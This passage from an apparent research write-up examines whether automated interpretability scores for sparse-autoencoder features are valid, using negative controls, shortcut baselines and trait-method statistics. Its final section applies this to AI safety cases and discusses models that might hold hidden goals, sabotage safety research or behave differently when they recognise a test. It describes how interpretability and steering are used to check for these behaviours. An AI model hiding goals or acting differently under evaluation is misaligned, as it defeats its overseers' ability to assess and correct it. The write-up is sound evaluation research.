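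The two kinds of bias also complicate the comparison of detection with clarity, the two measures of the passage trait in the crossed design. Detection gives overly broad explanations scores that are too high, and clarity does the same for overly narrow ones. This fits the earlier examples, in which the partial explanation about names like "Bryson" had high clarity and almost no purity, while "belt", which was too broad for its feature, had low clarity. Detection and clarity could therefore correlate weakly even if each works as designed. Near misses would lower the detection scores of overly broad explanations, but correcting clarity requires natural passages that activate the feature and that the explanation does not cover.

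A metric that fails these tests can still catch larger mistakes. In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used neurons with known functions, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, and checked whether correct explanations scored higher than incorrect ones. A result of 1 means that every correct pairing of neuron and explanation outscored every incorrect one, and guessing gives about 0. Correlation reached 0.88, F1 0.81 and balanced accuracy 0.80. Balanced accuracy did nearly as well as F1, presumably because most of the incorrect explanations named an unrelated concept. Top-and-random sampling, which is usual for simulation scores, lowered correlation from 0.88 to 0.66.

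### Shuffled explanations

A cruder control gives each feature another feature's explanation. If the scorer uses the explanation, the score should fall to chance, which is 0 for simulation and 0.5 for detection. Chen ran this control with Jev, the commercial model that chooses among stated answers, and with the open model Llama 3.1 8B.

| Test | Scorer | Real explanation | Shuffled explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
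| Simulation, 49 SAE features of GPT-2 small | Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 |
| Simulation, same features | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Simulation, 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL | Jev | 0.197 | 0.017 |
| Detection, 50 SAE features of GPT-2 small | Jev | 0.803 | 0.504 |

Both scorers pass the control. It also showed that two small open models could not do the task, since their simulation scores on the GPT-2 XL neurons were near zero with either kind of explanation.

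A scorer that passes this test can distinguish the right explanation from an unrelated one, but it may still fail to penalize an explanation twice as broad as it should be. Explainers are much more likely to produce an overly broad explanation than an unrelated one.

### Scores earned without an explanation

Chen's main control removes the explanation entirely and asks how well a simple rule can do from the way the test was built. The data come from Neuronpedia, a website that stores features, explanations and scores. Each of its fuzzing tests on GPT-2 small has 20 activating and five non-activating passages, and the software marks them as follows:

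1. In an activating passage, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage.
2. It counts all the active tokens in the activating passages, including weak ones, and rounds the average up to a whole number n.
3. In each non-activating passage, it marks n tokens.

The first step does not mark weakly active tokens, but the second step counts them. Non-activating passages therefore have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9 for activating ones. Answering "yes" whenever the number of marks differs from n gives a balanced accuracy of 0.969 over 1,001 stored tests of 500 features. Language models given the explanations averaged 0.838 on the same tests.

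The rule has an advantage because it uses n, which the scorers don't have. A second rule uses only the marks and answers "yes" when a passage has fewer marks than the passage with the most in the test. It scored 0.905, and 0.902 on another 500 features for which the scorers averaged 0.844. On 27 tests of Gemma 2 2B features, it scored 0.837 and the language models scored 0.794, but the uncertainty was too large to say which was better.

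In simulation tests, a token's position can give away the answer. Neuronpedia's passages for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and 91% of the activating ones peak on the ninth token, which is the middle one. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. On nearly the same kind of passages, Jev scored only 0.478 using the explanation. EleutherAI's current scoring software no longer centres passages by default, but its fuzzing test always marks the same position in non-activating passages. A rule that checks this position scored 0.978 on items Chen built with a copy of the procedure.

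A reliability study can't detect such leaks, because a cue present in every test doesn't make the scores vary. Such a cue would not show up in the effects of pipeline settings that van der Ben and colleagues measured.

### Separating tokens from passages in a simulation score

A simulation score also gives credit for two different abilities. One is to predict which passages have high activations overall, and the other is to predict which tokens within a passage are the active ones. Chen separates them with an exact formula:

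r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The within-passage correlation r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average from both. The between-passage correlation r_b is the correlation between the passages' average true and average predicted activations. η² is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. For example, if r_w = 0.2, r_b = 0.5, η = 0.3 and η̂ = 0.4, the within-passage term is 0.175 and the between-passage term is 0.06, for a score of about 0.235.

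A prediction that gives every token in a passage the same value can score at most η. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI explained in 2023, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Predictions using only each passage's average activation would therefore have beaten GPT-4's. OpenAI's files list the five top passages first, so their order alone gives much of this information. Predicting 1 for those five and 0 for the rest scores 0.227, although GPT-4 never saw the order.

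The split can change how to interpret a comparison between scorers. Jev scored 0.037 higher than GPT-4 on these neurons, but 0.027 of that difference came from the between-passage term. On the 49 SAE features, with passages cut at random points, the within-passage term contributed 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 and the between-passage term contributed 0.045, so that score mostly reflects the ability to find tokens.

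These terms correspond closely to the token and passage traits. A study could report r_w and r_b separately instead of treating simulation as a pure token measure, as long as it accounts for the errors they share because both come from the same passages.

### Whether scorers use the shortcuts

Although the shortcut exists, Chen found little evidence that scorers use it. To remove the marking cues, Chen gave each non-activating passage the marks of an activating one. Both the counting rule and a rule based on the middle token then performed at chance. Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by −0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.005 to 0.003). Gemma 3 27B's score rose by 0.028, mainly because it wrongly accepted fewer non-activating passages. If the cues had been inflating Gemma's score, removing them should have lowered it.

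Gemini 2.0 Flash is a possible exception. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. The difference for Llama was 4 points and could be due to chance. Passages with an off-centre peak may be harder, but both models received the same passages.

Jev's simulation scores were higher on Neuronpedia's passages than on natural text. When Chen varied length and cropping separately, shortening the passages raised scores by 0.084. Centring them, which creates a position cue that had seemed a likely cause, made almost no difference (−0.006).

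Chen also did not show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's ranking of features on Neuronpedia's passages was closer to its ranking on natural passages (0.73) than to the ranking produced by the middle-token rule (0.51). Removing the marking cues also left the gap between two Gemma 2 9B SAEs almost unchanged, at 0.004 (−0.007 to 0.015). Both results are limited. Chen's test for distorted rankings detected no distortion even after Chen planted a position cue, but the cue hardly changed the ranking, so it is unknown how large a distortion the test would detect. The Llama run also did not reproduce the published gap between the two SAEs.

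The leaks matter more when a score's level is used as evidence for an explanation. An accuracy of 0.84 is not evidence on its own if counting marks gives 0.97 on the same test. Chen proposes treating a score as evidence only if it beats every rule that ignores the explanation and the score from a shuffled explanation does not.

Shuffling the explanations may not be enough to show how much a score depends on them. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's passages scored 0.526 with the real explanations and 31% of that with shuffled ones, which suggests that most of its score came from the explanations. But a copy trained without any explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. The shuffled explanations may have pushed the first model toward wrong predictions and hidden how much it could have learned from the passages alone.

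The repairs take little work. Researchers can cut passages at random points, copy the marks for non-activating passages from activating ones, and report how well the best explanation-free rule does next to each score. Detection shows no marks, so the fuzzing cues can't affect it.

### Language models with random weights

The next control keeps the scoring test as it is and replaces the language model under study with one that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* does this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers trained new SAEs on several versions of each model:

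- The ordinary trained model.
- The model at the start of training, before it had learned anything.
- The trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance. One variant kept the original embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input, and another replaced those as well.
- The trained model with fresh random noise in place of the embedding every time a token occurs, so that no token has a consistent representation.

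Llama 3.1 70B then explained and scored 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped. The version with fresh noise stayed near chance. But random weights gave lower scores for the smallest models, and Anthropic's earlier comparison on a one-layer model also found a clear difference.

The result for fresh noise shows that a feature needs some consistent trigger to score well on fuzzing. Random models evidently have plenty of features with one. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature is active on the word "trainers", whether it means tennis coaches, medical training devices or running shoes, and another is active on "papers". The trained model has features like these too, but it also has one for economic development, which is closer to what people hope to find.

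To separate the two kinds of feature, the researchers measured how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If p(w) is the share of its total activation that falls on token w, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of log 8. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed lower in the random models, where features with higher entropy tended to have worse fuzzing scores. Only the trained model had a group of features with both high entropy and high scores.

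Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, since the features from the noise version had high entropy and no meaning. But combining entropy with fuzzing scores reveals something that the average fuzzing score misses. Comparing trained and random models at the same level of entropy would test fuzzing more fairly than comparing their average scores.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Even if the language model is properly trained, an SAE might produce explainable features without finding the concepts the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fixing parts of the SAE at random values and training the rest. In one version, the decoder directions stay random. In another, the encoder directions stay random, so the encoder can learn only the threshold at which each feature becomes active. A "soft-frozen" version lets each decoder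 direction move, as long as it keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The table shows results for one SAE architecture, BatchTopK, in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The probing score uses the single best feature for each concept, and the causal editing score is RAVEL's combined score.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
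| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On a detection-style test of explanations, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen baseline scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their random baselines match fully trained SAEs, and that current metrics can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

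That conclusion best fits the soft-frozen version, the least random of the three. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any other direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so reaching 0.6 would be a lot of learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of about 0.3 with another direction. The editing score fell only slightly, to 0.68, and the probing score to 0.64.

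The choice of which part to freeze matters even more for explanation scores. Detection depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder is still trained in both versions with a frozen decoder. High detection scores in those versions are therefore no more surprising than Chanin's finding that shuffling a decoder leaves the scores unchanged. The random encoder is the proper control for an input-side score, and it does lower detection scores. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. Detection therefore passes this control on average, though a random encoder still produces some features with clear explanations.

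Probing comes closer to failing because, with about 74,000 features to choose from, the best one will often match a concept partly by luck. Even a random encoder scores well above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Across all the models, layers and frozen versions, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each comparison used only three random seeds, so a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

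On Llama 3 8B, one of the frozen SAEs explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing. It still scored 0.485 on editing, close to the 0.527 scored by the fully trained SAE of the same type. Half of RAVEL's combined score is for leaving other facts unchanged, and an SAE that changes nothing can do well on that half. The similar scores on this model probably mean that none of the SAEs edited facts well.

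### Human labels and untrained autoencoders

Scores that use labels from outside the model may be harder to satisfy by accident. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested this on image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, using two large collections of pictures that people had already labelled. One is labelled with detailed attributes of birds, such as a striped belly, and the other with everyday objects.

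Their matching score finds up to three SAE features for each label and computes the F1 score between the label and the pictures on which at least one of those features is active. A second measure, TAPAScore, uses pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. If an image editor changes a bird's belly from solid to striped, the features matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off:

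TAPAScore = average change for the added attribute − average change for the removed attribute

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with purely random activations. The matching score dropped clearly in both controls, and TAPAScore fell to nearly zero. Three existing measures did worse. A score for the similarity of the pictures that activate a feature barely changed. A score based on predicting labels from features failed on the birds but not on the objects. A measure of how well the SAE preserves similarities between pictures was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

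An untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than one trained with a part frozen, because none of it has adapted to the data. Also, not all the existing measures were designed to rate whole SAEs, and averaging them over every feature may have made them less sensitive.

The matching score still needs a correction for size, because an untrained SAE with more features has more chances of matching a label and so scores higher. Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's score from the trained one's before comparing SAEs of different sizes. The same correction would make sense for probing on language models.

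Two measures can both pass a negative control and still rank trained SAEs differently. Matching and TAPAScore both distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. Across SAEs, the two correlated positively on the birds, but on the objects the correlation was near zero when each label could match several features and negative when it could match only one. In many of the SAE designs, label matching kept improving as the SAEs got larger, while their responses to the edited pictures became less reliable.

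### When a high score on a control is correct

"Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers" offers a defence of the scores. Text has structure before any model processes it, because each word occurs in only a small share of passages, and random weights may preserve that structure. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz plus noise, where z is a list of mostly zero values for the concepts present and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z plus noise. This changes the directions but leaves the same few concepts active, so an SAE can still find them.

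Real networks also have non-linear steps, so the researchers passed artificial data through small random networks. The outputs were about equally easy to describe with a few active features whether or not the inputs had such structure, which suggests that random networks may create some of this structure. The researchers leave open which explanation matters more for the Pythia results.

If a feature in a random model is active on "papers", then "the word papers" is a correct explanation and deserves a high fuzzing score. The score would be wrong only as evidence that the model had learned something. This seems right for simple word features, and it means that the random-weights control tests one interpretation of the score, namely that it shows what the model has learned. High scores on random models are therefore a problem for someone who claims to have found the model's learned concepts,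 but not for someone who only wants to know what activates a feature.

The defence assumes that the explanations of random features are accurate, and some are not. One random feature is active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", but its explanation describes people or entities with authority over something. Shuffling the explanations of a random model's features would combine two controls and test the assumption. If the shuffled explanations scored at chance, the original high scores would reflect real triggers. If they also scored well, the test itself would be flawed.

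The expected result of each control therefore depends on what the researcher wants the score to show.

| Control | Expected result for a valid score | What failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Extra labels, or a broader explanation | Falls clearly | The score accepts explanations that are too broad |
| Missing labels, or a narrower explanation | Falls clearly | The score accepts explanations that are too narrow |
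| Shuffled explanation | Falls to chance | The scorer gets its answers from something other than the explanation |
| Rule that sees only how the test was built | Does worse than the scorer | The level of the score is not evidence about the explanation, though rankings may still be valid |
| Fresh noise for every token | Falls to chance | The score is high even for features without a consistent trigger |
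| Language model with random weights | Falls if the claim is about learned concepts; may stay high if it is only about triggers | The score can't show that the model learned the concept |
| SAE with a random encoder | Falls if the claim is that the SAE learned what activates its features | The score can't separate learned triggers from random ones |
| SAE with a random decoder | Output-side scores fall; input-side scores may stay high | An output-side score that stays high doesn't depend on learned directions |
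| Untrained SAE of the same size | Falls clearly | The score may come from having many features to choose from |

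## Modelling the full matrix and setting decision rules

Negative controls can expose particular mistakes, but a crossed study of three traits and two methods still leaves fifteen correlations to interpret. Statistical models of such a table start from a simple assumption:

score = trait part + method part + error

For standardised scores, two loadings set the size of the first two parts: λ is the weight of the trait and γ is the weight of the method. The model treats traits, methods and errors as unrelated to one another, so the correlation between two scores is

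r = λ₁λ₂ × (correlation between their traits) + γ₁γ₂ × (correlation between their methods)

The trait correlation is 1 when two scores share a trait, and the method correlation is 1 when they share a method. Suppose detection and fuzzing use the same judge, each has a trait loading of 0.8 and a method loading of 0.4, and the passage and token traits correlate at 0.5. The traits contribute 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 to the correlation between the two scores, and the shared judge contributes 0.4 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.16. The scores then correlate at 0.48, and a third of that comes from the shared judge.

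### Factor models of traits and methods

Confirmatory factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. Its most general version lets the traits correlate with one another, and likewise the methods. Marsh and colleagues describe this version as a conceptual gold standard but not an empirical one, because estimation often fails to converge or gives impossible answers such as a negative variance.

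Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data*, fitted the general model to 255 matrices of real survey data and 180 simulated ones. The model gave a proper solution for only 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones, and it almost always failed with small matrices and small samples.

The six-measure design is too small for the general model, however many features a researcher scores, because six measures have only 21 variances and covariances, but the model has 22 unknowns: 12 loadings, 6 error variances, 3 correlations between traits and 1 between methods. Adding a third method would give 45 variances and covariances for 33 unknowns.

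One alternative drops the method factors and lets the errors of scores that share a method correlate instead. This version gave Marsh and Bailey proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. With only two methods it can't determine every loading, but it does determine the correlation between any two traits. For passage and token, the formula is

φ = √[ r(passage judged, token direct) × r(token judged, passage direct) / ( r(passage judged, passage direct) × r(token judged, token direct) ) ]

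The loadings cancel, and so does random measurement error. But we have to assume that the two methods have nothing in common. If the judge and the writer are both language models with the same gaps in knowledge, all four correlations are too high and φ is too close to 1.

Another alternative takes one method as the reference. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (Geiser, Bishop and Lockhart, 2015) distinguishes interchangeable methods from structurally different ones. Students who rate a professor are interchangeable, because another random group of students could replace them. A teenager's own report of depression and a parent's report are structurally different. In interpretability, rewordings of a judge's prompt are roughly interchangeable, but judging natural text and measuring activations on generated text are structurally different.

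For structurally different methods, the model splits each non-reference score into a part that the reference predicts and a remainder. Direct measurement is the natural reference because it uses the activations and probabilities of the model under study. If detection and clarity correlate at 0.60 after correction for error, clarity predicts 36% of the stable variance in detection, and the other 64% is specific to the judged method. The trait now means "accuracy about passages, as clarity measures it", so it includes clarity's tendency to score overly narrow explanations too highly.

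Choosing the reference in advance also keeps the data from determining it. In simulations by Geiser and colleagues, a factor collapsed more often, with loadings or variance near zero, when the model gave every structurally different method its own factor. They cite a study of quality of life in which the specific factor for mental health collapsed and the supposedly general factor then represented mental health. The usual fit measures often failed to show that a model was wrong.

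### The old criteria with corrected correlations

Marsh and colleagues avoid most of these problems by not modelling traits and methods as separate factors at all. Their extended Campbell-Fiske framework has three steps:

1. Measure every combination of trait and method with several indicators, preferably three or more, and fit a model with one factor per combination.
2. If that model fits, take the correlations between its factors. These are already corrected for measurement error.
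3. Apply Campbell and Fiske's criteria to these correlations, with a standard error for each comparison.

For an interpretability study, the indicators could be three scores per cell, each from a separate set of passages. The model would then have 18 indicators for six factors, with 51 unknowns to estimate from 171 variances and covariances. Such models rarely have trouble converging. Marsh and colleagues set a minimum of two traits, two methods and about 200 units. The correction removes only errors that differ between the sets of passages. A judge that systematically misscores chemistry features will do so in all three sets, so the error stays in the correlations as method variance.

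Their demonstration uses data from 18,047 school students in four countries. It covers five traits, such as self-concept and achievement, in five school subjects, which take the place of methods. Correlations averaged 0.43 for the same trait in different subjects, 0.39 for different traits in the same subject and 0.15 for different traits in different subjects. The traits therefore pass criterion 2 by 0.28 but criterion 3 by only 0.04, and the criterion 3 margin for mathematics was zero.

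Marsh and colleagues also treat the two sides of the design symmetrically, so the margin of 0.04 in favour of traits is a margin of −0.04 for anyone who wants to show that the subjects are distinct. The same trade-off applies to judged and direct scores. A researcher studying how well language models can use explanations may regard the judge's contribution as the finding, while one studying the features will regard it as contamination.

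### Splitting the variance

The three averages also give a quick division of the variance:

| Part | Calculation | Student data |
|---|---|---|
| General differences between units | Neither | 0.15 |
| Specific to a trait | Same trait − neither | 0.28 |
| Specific to a method (here, a subject) | Same method − neither | 0.24 |
| Specific to one combination | 1 − same trait − same method + neither | 0.33 |

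This calculation is closely related to generalisability theory, which divides the variance of a score among all the conditions of measurement. In a worked example from *Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992), raters score people's essays on several prompts. The variance has seven parts: one each for people, prompts and raters, three for their pairwise interactions, and one for the three-way interaction.

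The equivalent design for detection scores has features, passages and scorers. Each feature has its own passages, so some parts of the variance merge and five remain. Suppose 50% of the variance comes from features, 30% from passages, 5% from scorers finding different features hard, and 15% from the residual. With one set of passages and one scorer, the reliability is 0.50. Using four sets of passages would raise it to 0.75, while using four scorers would raise it to only 0.59.

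Generalisability theory is therefore the better tool for planning repeats. It is less suited to comparing judged and direct measurement, because its standard form treats the conditions as a random sample from a large set. That assumption can hold for passages, but not for two deliberately chosen methods. Dividing the variance into parts also averages over traits, which can hide a single trait that has no discriminant validity. The extended framework is better for judging validity because it shows each correlation separately.

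### Layers, ceilings and rare features

Psychologists developed these models mainly for people's answers to questionnaires. Interpretability scores differ in several ways that can distort the correlations.

Features come in groups, since each belongs to a layer, an SAE and a language model. Suppose differences between layers account for 30% of the variance in each of two scores, the layer averages correlate at 0.9, and the scores correlate at 0.3 within layers. The overall correlation is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.48, which matches neither the correlation within layers nor the correlation between them. The researcher should subtract each group's average before computing the matrix and report the correlation between group averages separately. With only four layers, the correlation between layer averages is based on four points, so it provides little information.

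Before combining groups, the researcher should also check that the measures work the same way in each one. Marsh and colleagues pooled data from their four countries only after testing this. If several scorers each judge features from every layer, each score belongs to both a layer and a scorer. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* describes extensions of trait-method models for such data.

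Many scores also have limits. Detection can't exceed 1, and faithfulness is close to 0 for most features. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, use two thermometers to show how such limits can weaken a correlation. One works only above freezing and the other only below. Both measure temperature, but their readings correlate at only about 0.45, because at any given time one of them shows zero. A detection test that is too easy and an effect test that is too hard could also correlate weakly, even if they measured the same thing. Rank correlations or log-odds reduce the influence of skewed scores, but they can't recover differences that a test never registered. A pilot study should show whether scores pile up at a limit, so that the researcher can change the difficulty of the passages.

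Scores for rare features come from fewer passages and contain more error, so a single reliability figure overcorrects common features and undercorrects rare ones. Computing the correlations separately for bands of activation frequency would reveal this. Frequency may also raise or lower all the scores together. If frequency correlates at 0.4 with each of two scores that correlate at 0.5 with each other, the correlation between the scores with frequency held constant is 0.40.

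Some cells will also be empty, especially for the direct token measure, which needs generated texts that activate the feature. Dropping features with empty cells removes many of the worst explanations. A researcher can run the analysis twice, once without these features and once with the lowest possible score in each empty cell, and treat a conclusion as firm only if it holds both times.

### How many features a study needs

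Suppose a researcher wants to tell a correlation of 0.60 from one of 0.50, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], turns the correlations into 0.693 and 0.549. If they come from two independent sets of features, each set needs

n = 3 + 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (0.693 − 0.549)² ≈ 760

In a crossed study, both correlations come from the same features and usually share a measure. For example, criterion 3 compares detection's correlation with clarity to its correlation with fuzzing. *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?* (García‐Pérez, 2024) sets out ten tests for this situation. One, the Dunn–Clark test, replaces the 2 in the formula with 2 − 2c, where c is the correlation between the two estimates. The value of c depends mostly on the third correlation, here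 between clarity and fuzzing.

| Third correlation | Features needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 850 |
| 0.3 | 650 |
| 0.5 | 490 |
| 0.8 | 210 |

Using the same features saves a lot only if the third correlation is high. For criterion 3, that correlation is always between measures that share neither trait nor method, so it will often be low. This makes 650 a more realistic figure than 490.

All these figures assume that 0.60 and 0.50 are the observed correlations. If they are instead corrected for unreliability, and every score has a reliability of 0.8, the observed correlations are 0.48 and 0.40. Two independent sets then need about 1,590 features each, and a single set with a corrected third correlation of 0.5 needs about 1,100. A feature with several explanations still counts as one feature in these totals.

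The formulas also assume normally distributed scores. García‐Pérez found that even the better tests were not robust to all the kinds of non-normal data he tried. A bootstrap, which recomputes the whole matrix on thousands of random resamples of the features, is safer for the final analysis. To draw conclusions about layers or models outside the study, the researcher needs to include many layers or models in the study and should resample whole layers or models.

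### Rules to fix in advance

Writing down the decision rules before seeing the results prevents a researcher from choosing among fifteen correlations and several ways to correct them to support almost any conclusion.

Rönkkö and Cho offer starting thresholds based on the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for a corrected correlation. They treat a limit below 0.8 as no evidence of a problem with discriminant validity, 0.8 to 0.9 as a marginal problem, 0.9 to 1 as a moderate one, and 1 as a severe one. The thresholds summarise how researchers have judged such correlations in practice, and Rönkkö and Cho expect people to adjust them to the case.

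They designed this system for studies with one method. In a crossed study, it makes more sense to apply the thresholds to φ, the estimated correlation between two traits. A corrected correlation of 0.65 between detection and fuzzing is below 0.8, but it is not evidence of two traits if two measures of the same trait correlate at only 0.64.

The following rules use corrected correlations and 95% confidence intervals:

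1. **Check the data.** If any measure has a reliability below 0.8, fails its shuffled-explanation control or piles up at a limit, the study is inconclusive for that trait.
2. **Look for method variance.** The same-trait average is the variance that survives a change of method, and the same-method average minus the neither average is the variance tied to the method. If the second is clearly larger, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero, the scores are mostly method variance.
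3. **Check convergence.** A trait's two measures should correlate at more than 0.5, even at the lower end of the interval. If they don't, the study has not measured that trait well enough to compare it with others.
4. **Compare each pair of traits.** If the whole interval for φ is above 0.9, treat the pair as one construct. If the whole interval is below 0.8, and both same-trait correlations exceed the pair's same-method correlations, treat them as two. Any other result is inconclusive.

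Finding a single construct would mean only that one score is enough to rank the features in that population. Rönkkö and Cho give the example of biological sex and gender identity, which can correlate at more than 0.99 but are still different things. Triggers and effects could correlate that strongly in ordinary SAEs, but shuffling the decoder would change the effects without changing the triggers.

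### An invented dataset

Suppose a study scores 1,000 features, 250 from each of four layers, and subtracts the layer averages. Every measure has a reliability of 0.8 and passes its controls. The corrected correlations are:

| | Passage, judged | Token, judged | Effect, judged | Passage, direct | Token, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token, judged | 0.65 | | | | |
| Effect, judged | 0.31 | 0.27 | | | |
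| Passage, direct | **0.64** | 0.48 | 0.15 | | |
| Token, direct | 0.51 | **0.60** | 0.12 | 0.60 | |
| Effect, direct | 0.16 | 0.12 | **0.60** | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The correlations average 0.61 for the same trait measured by different methods, 0.38 for different traits measured by the same method, and 0.26 when both trait and method differ. The variance tied to the method is the difference between the last two averages, about 0.13 before rounding. This is far less than 0.61, so the scores are not mostly method variance. Convergence is also adequate, since the lower limits of the three same-trait correlations are about 0.58, 0.54 and 0.54.

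The pairs of traits give different results:

| Pair | φ | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage and effect | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 | Two constructs |
| Token and effect | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 | Two constructs |
| Passage and token | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 | Inconclusive |

The judged passage and token scores correlate at 0.65, slightly more than either trait correlates with itself across methods. The averages alone would have suggested three distinct traits, because the low correlations with the effect measures pull the same-method average down to 0.38, well below the same-trait average of 0.61.

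A shared weakness in the judge and the writer could have inflated the cross-method correlations. If it added 0.10 to all nine, removing it would lower φ to 0.76 for passage and token and to about 0.11 for passage and effect. The effect trait would still be separate, and passage and token would still be close to the threshold.

The researcher should report effect scores separately and make no claim about whether passage and token are one construct. Testing more features might settle the question, but if φ is really 0.75, it would take roughly 3,000 features to have an 80% chance of an interval entirely below 0.8. Using harder passages, with the right token in the wrong context, may take less work because they directly test for explanations that get one trait right and the other wrong.

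## What validity failures mean for safety cases that use interpretability

A researcher who can't tell whether two scores measure one construct or two can say so and collect more data, but a company deciding whether to release a model can less easily accept an inconclusive answer. If the company's evidence includes a labelled feature, a fault in the score used to support the label can lead to the wrong decision.

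### How a safety case links claims to evidence

A safety case is a document in which the people responsible for a system argue that it is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives a standard definition, beginning "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The practice began formally in the UK and has spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Engineers start a safety case when development begins and revise it until the system goes out of service.

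*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough", so a developer can't meet it just by following a standard or running the best available tests. A claim such as "our features have an average detection score of 0.9" can therefore only be evidence, and the developer still has to argue why that score means harm is less likely.

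The components form a tree, which engineers often draw as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. An invented branch might look like this:

- **Main claim:** The model will not sabotage safety research inside the company.
- **Supporting claim:** The model has no hidden goal that would lead it to do so.
- **Evidence:** Researchers searched the model's features for such a goal and found none.
- **Assumption:** The search would probably have found such a goal.

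A validity failure removes the assumption that makes the evidence relevant to the claim, even though the researchers did find nothing. If the search is the claim's only support, that branch of the safety case fails, but if behavioural tests also support the claim, the case only gets weaker.

There are no agreed rules for judging safety arguments about AI. *Safety Cases* (2024), an early attempt to list these arguments, describes the subject as far from a settled science and notes that researchers disagree about how strong the arguments are.

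### How Anthropic uses interpretability now

Anthropic's risk reports work much like safety cases and show what interpretability contributes in practice. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Claude Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold for which Anthropic expects to need such a case, so the report was a rehearsal, and Anthropic (2025) described it as not yet "load-bearing" under its policy.

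The February 2026 report, on Claude Opus 4.6, gives interpretability a more definite role. Anthropic argues that the model has no dangerous goal that it pursues consistently across many situations, and makes three claims in support:

1. Models that Anthropic trains with its current methods are unlikely to develop such a goal.
2. An assessment found no evidence of one in this model. It combined simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of real use and external testing.
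3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such a goal from that assessment.

Anthropic considers none of these claims sufficient by itself. For the assessment, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks investigating the model, partly by hand and partly with semi-automated agents. Anthropic thinks they would probably have caught a misaligned goal that was active in many kinds of context, but not one that was active only in contexts they didn't study. It also says it doesn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive answer by studying the model alone.

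This argument does not visibly depend on explanation scores. Anthropic's account of the investigation reports no simulation, detection or intervention scores, and relies on a judgement about what the researchers would have noticed. If a study showed that detection and fuzzing scores were invalid, the wording of the argument would not need to change.

Feature labels matter more. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for its later model Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE for one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Its feature labels include "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". The researchers found the causally important features with gradient attributions, which estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output. An attribution can show that a feature influences an answer, but it doesn't test the label.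 A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might strongly influence the answer even if it responds to any text that resembles a detective story.

Anthropic also used the model's internals to improve its behavioural tests. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, so the researchers steered Opus 4.6 away from internal features that could lead it to believe this. They ran most of the evaluations that mattered to their argument both with and without the steering. This use depends on output-side validity, because the steering has to reduce the model's belief that it is being tested without generally disrupting its behaviour. A detection score for the features would provide little evidence that the steering meets either requirement.

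### The August 2026 report and METR's review

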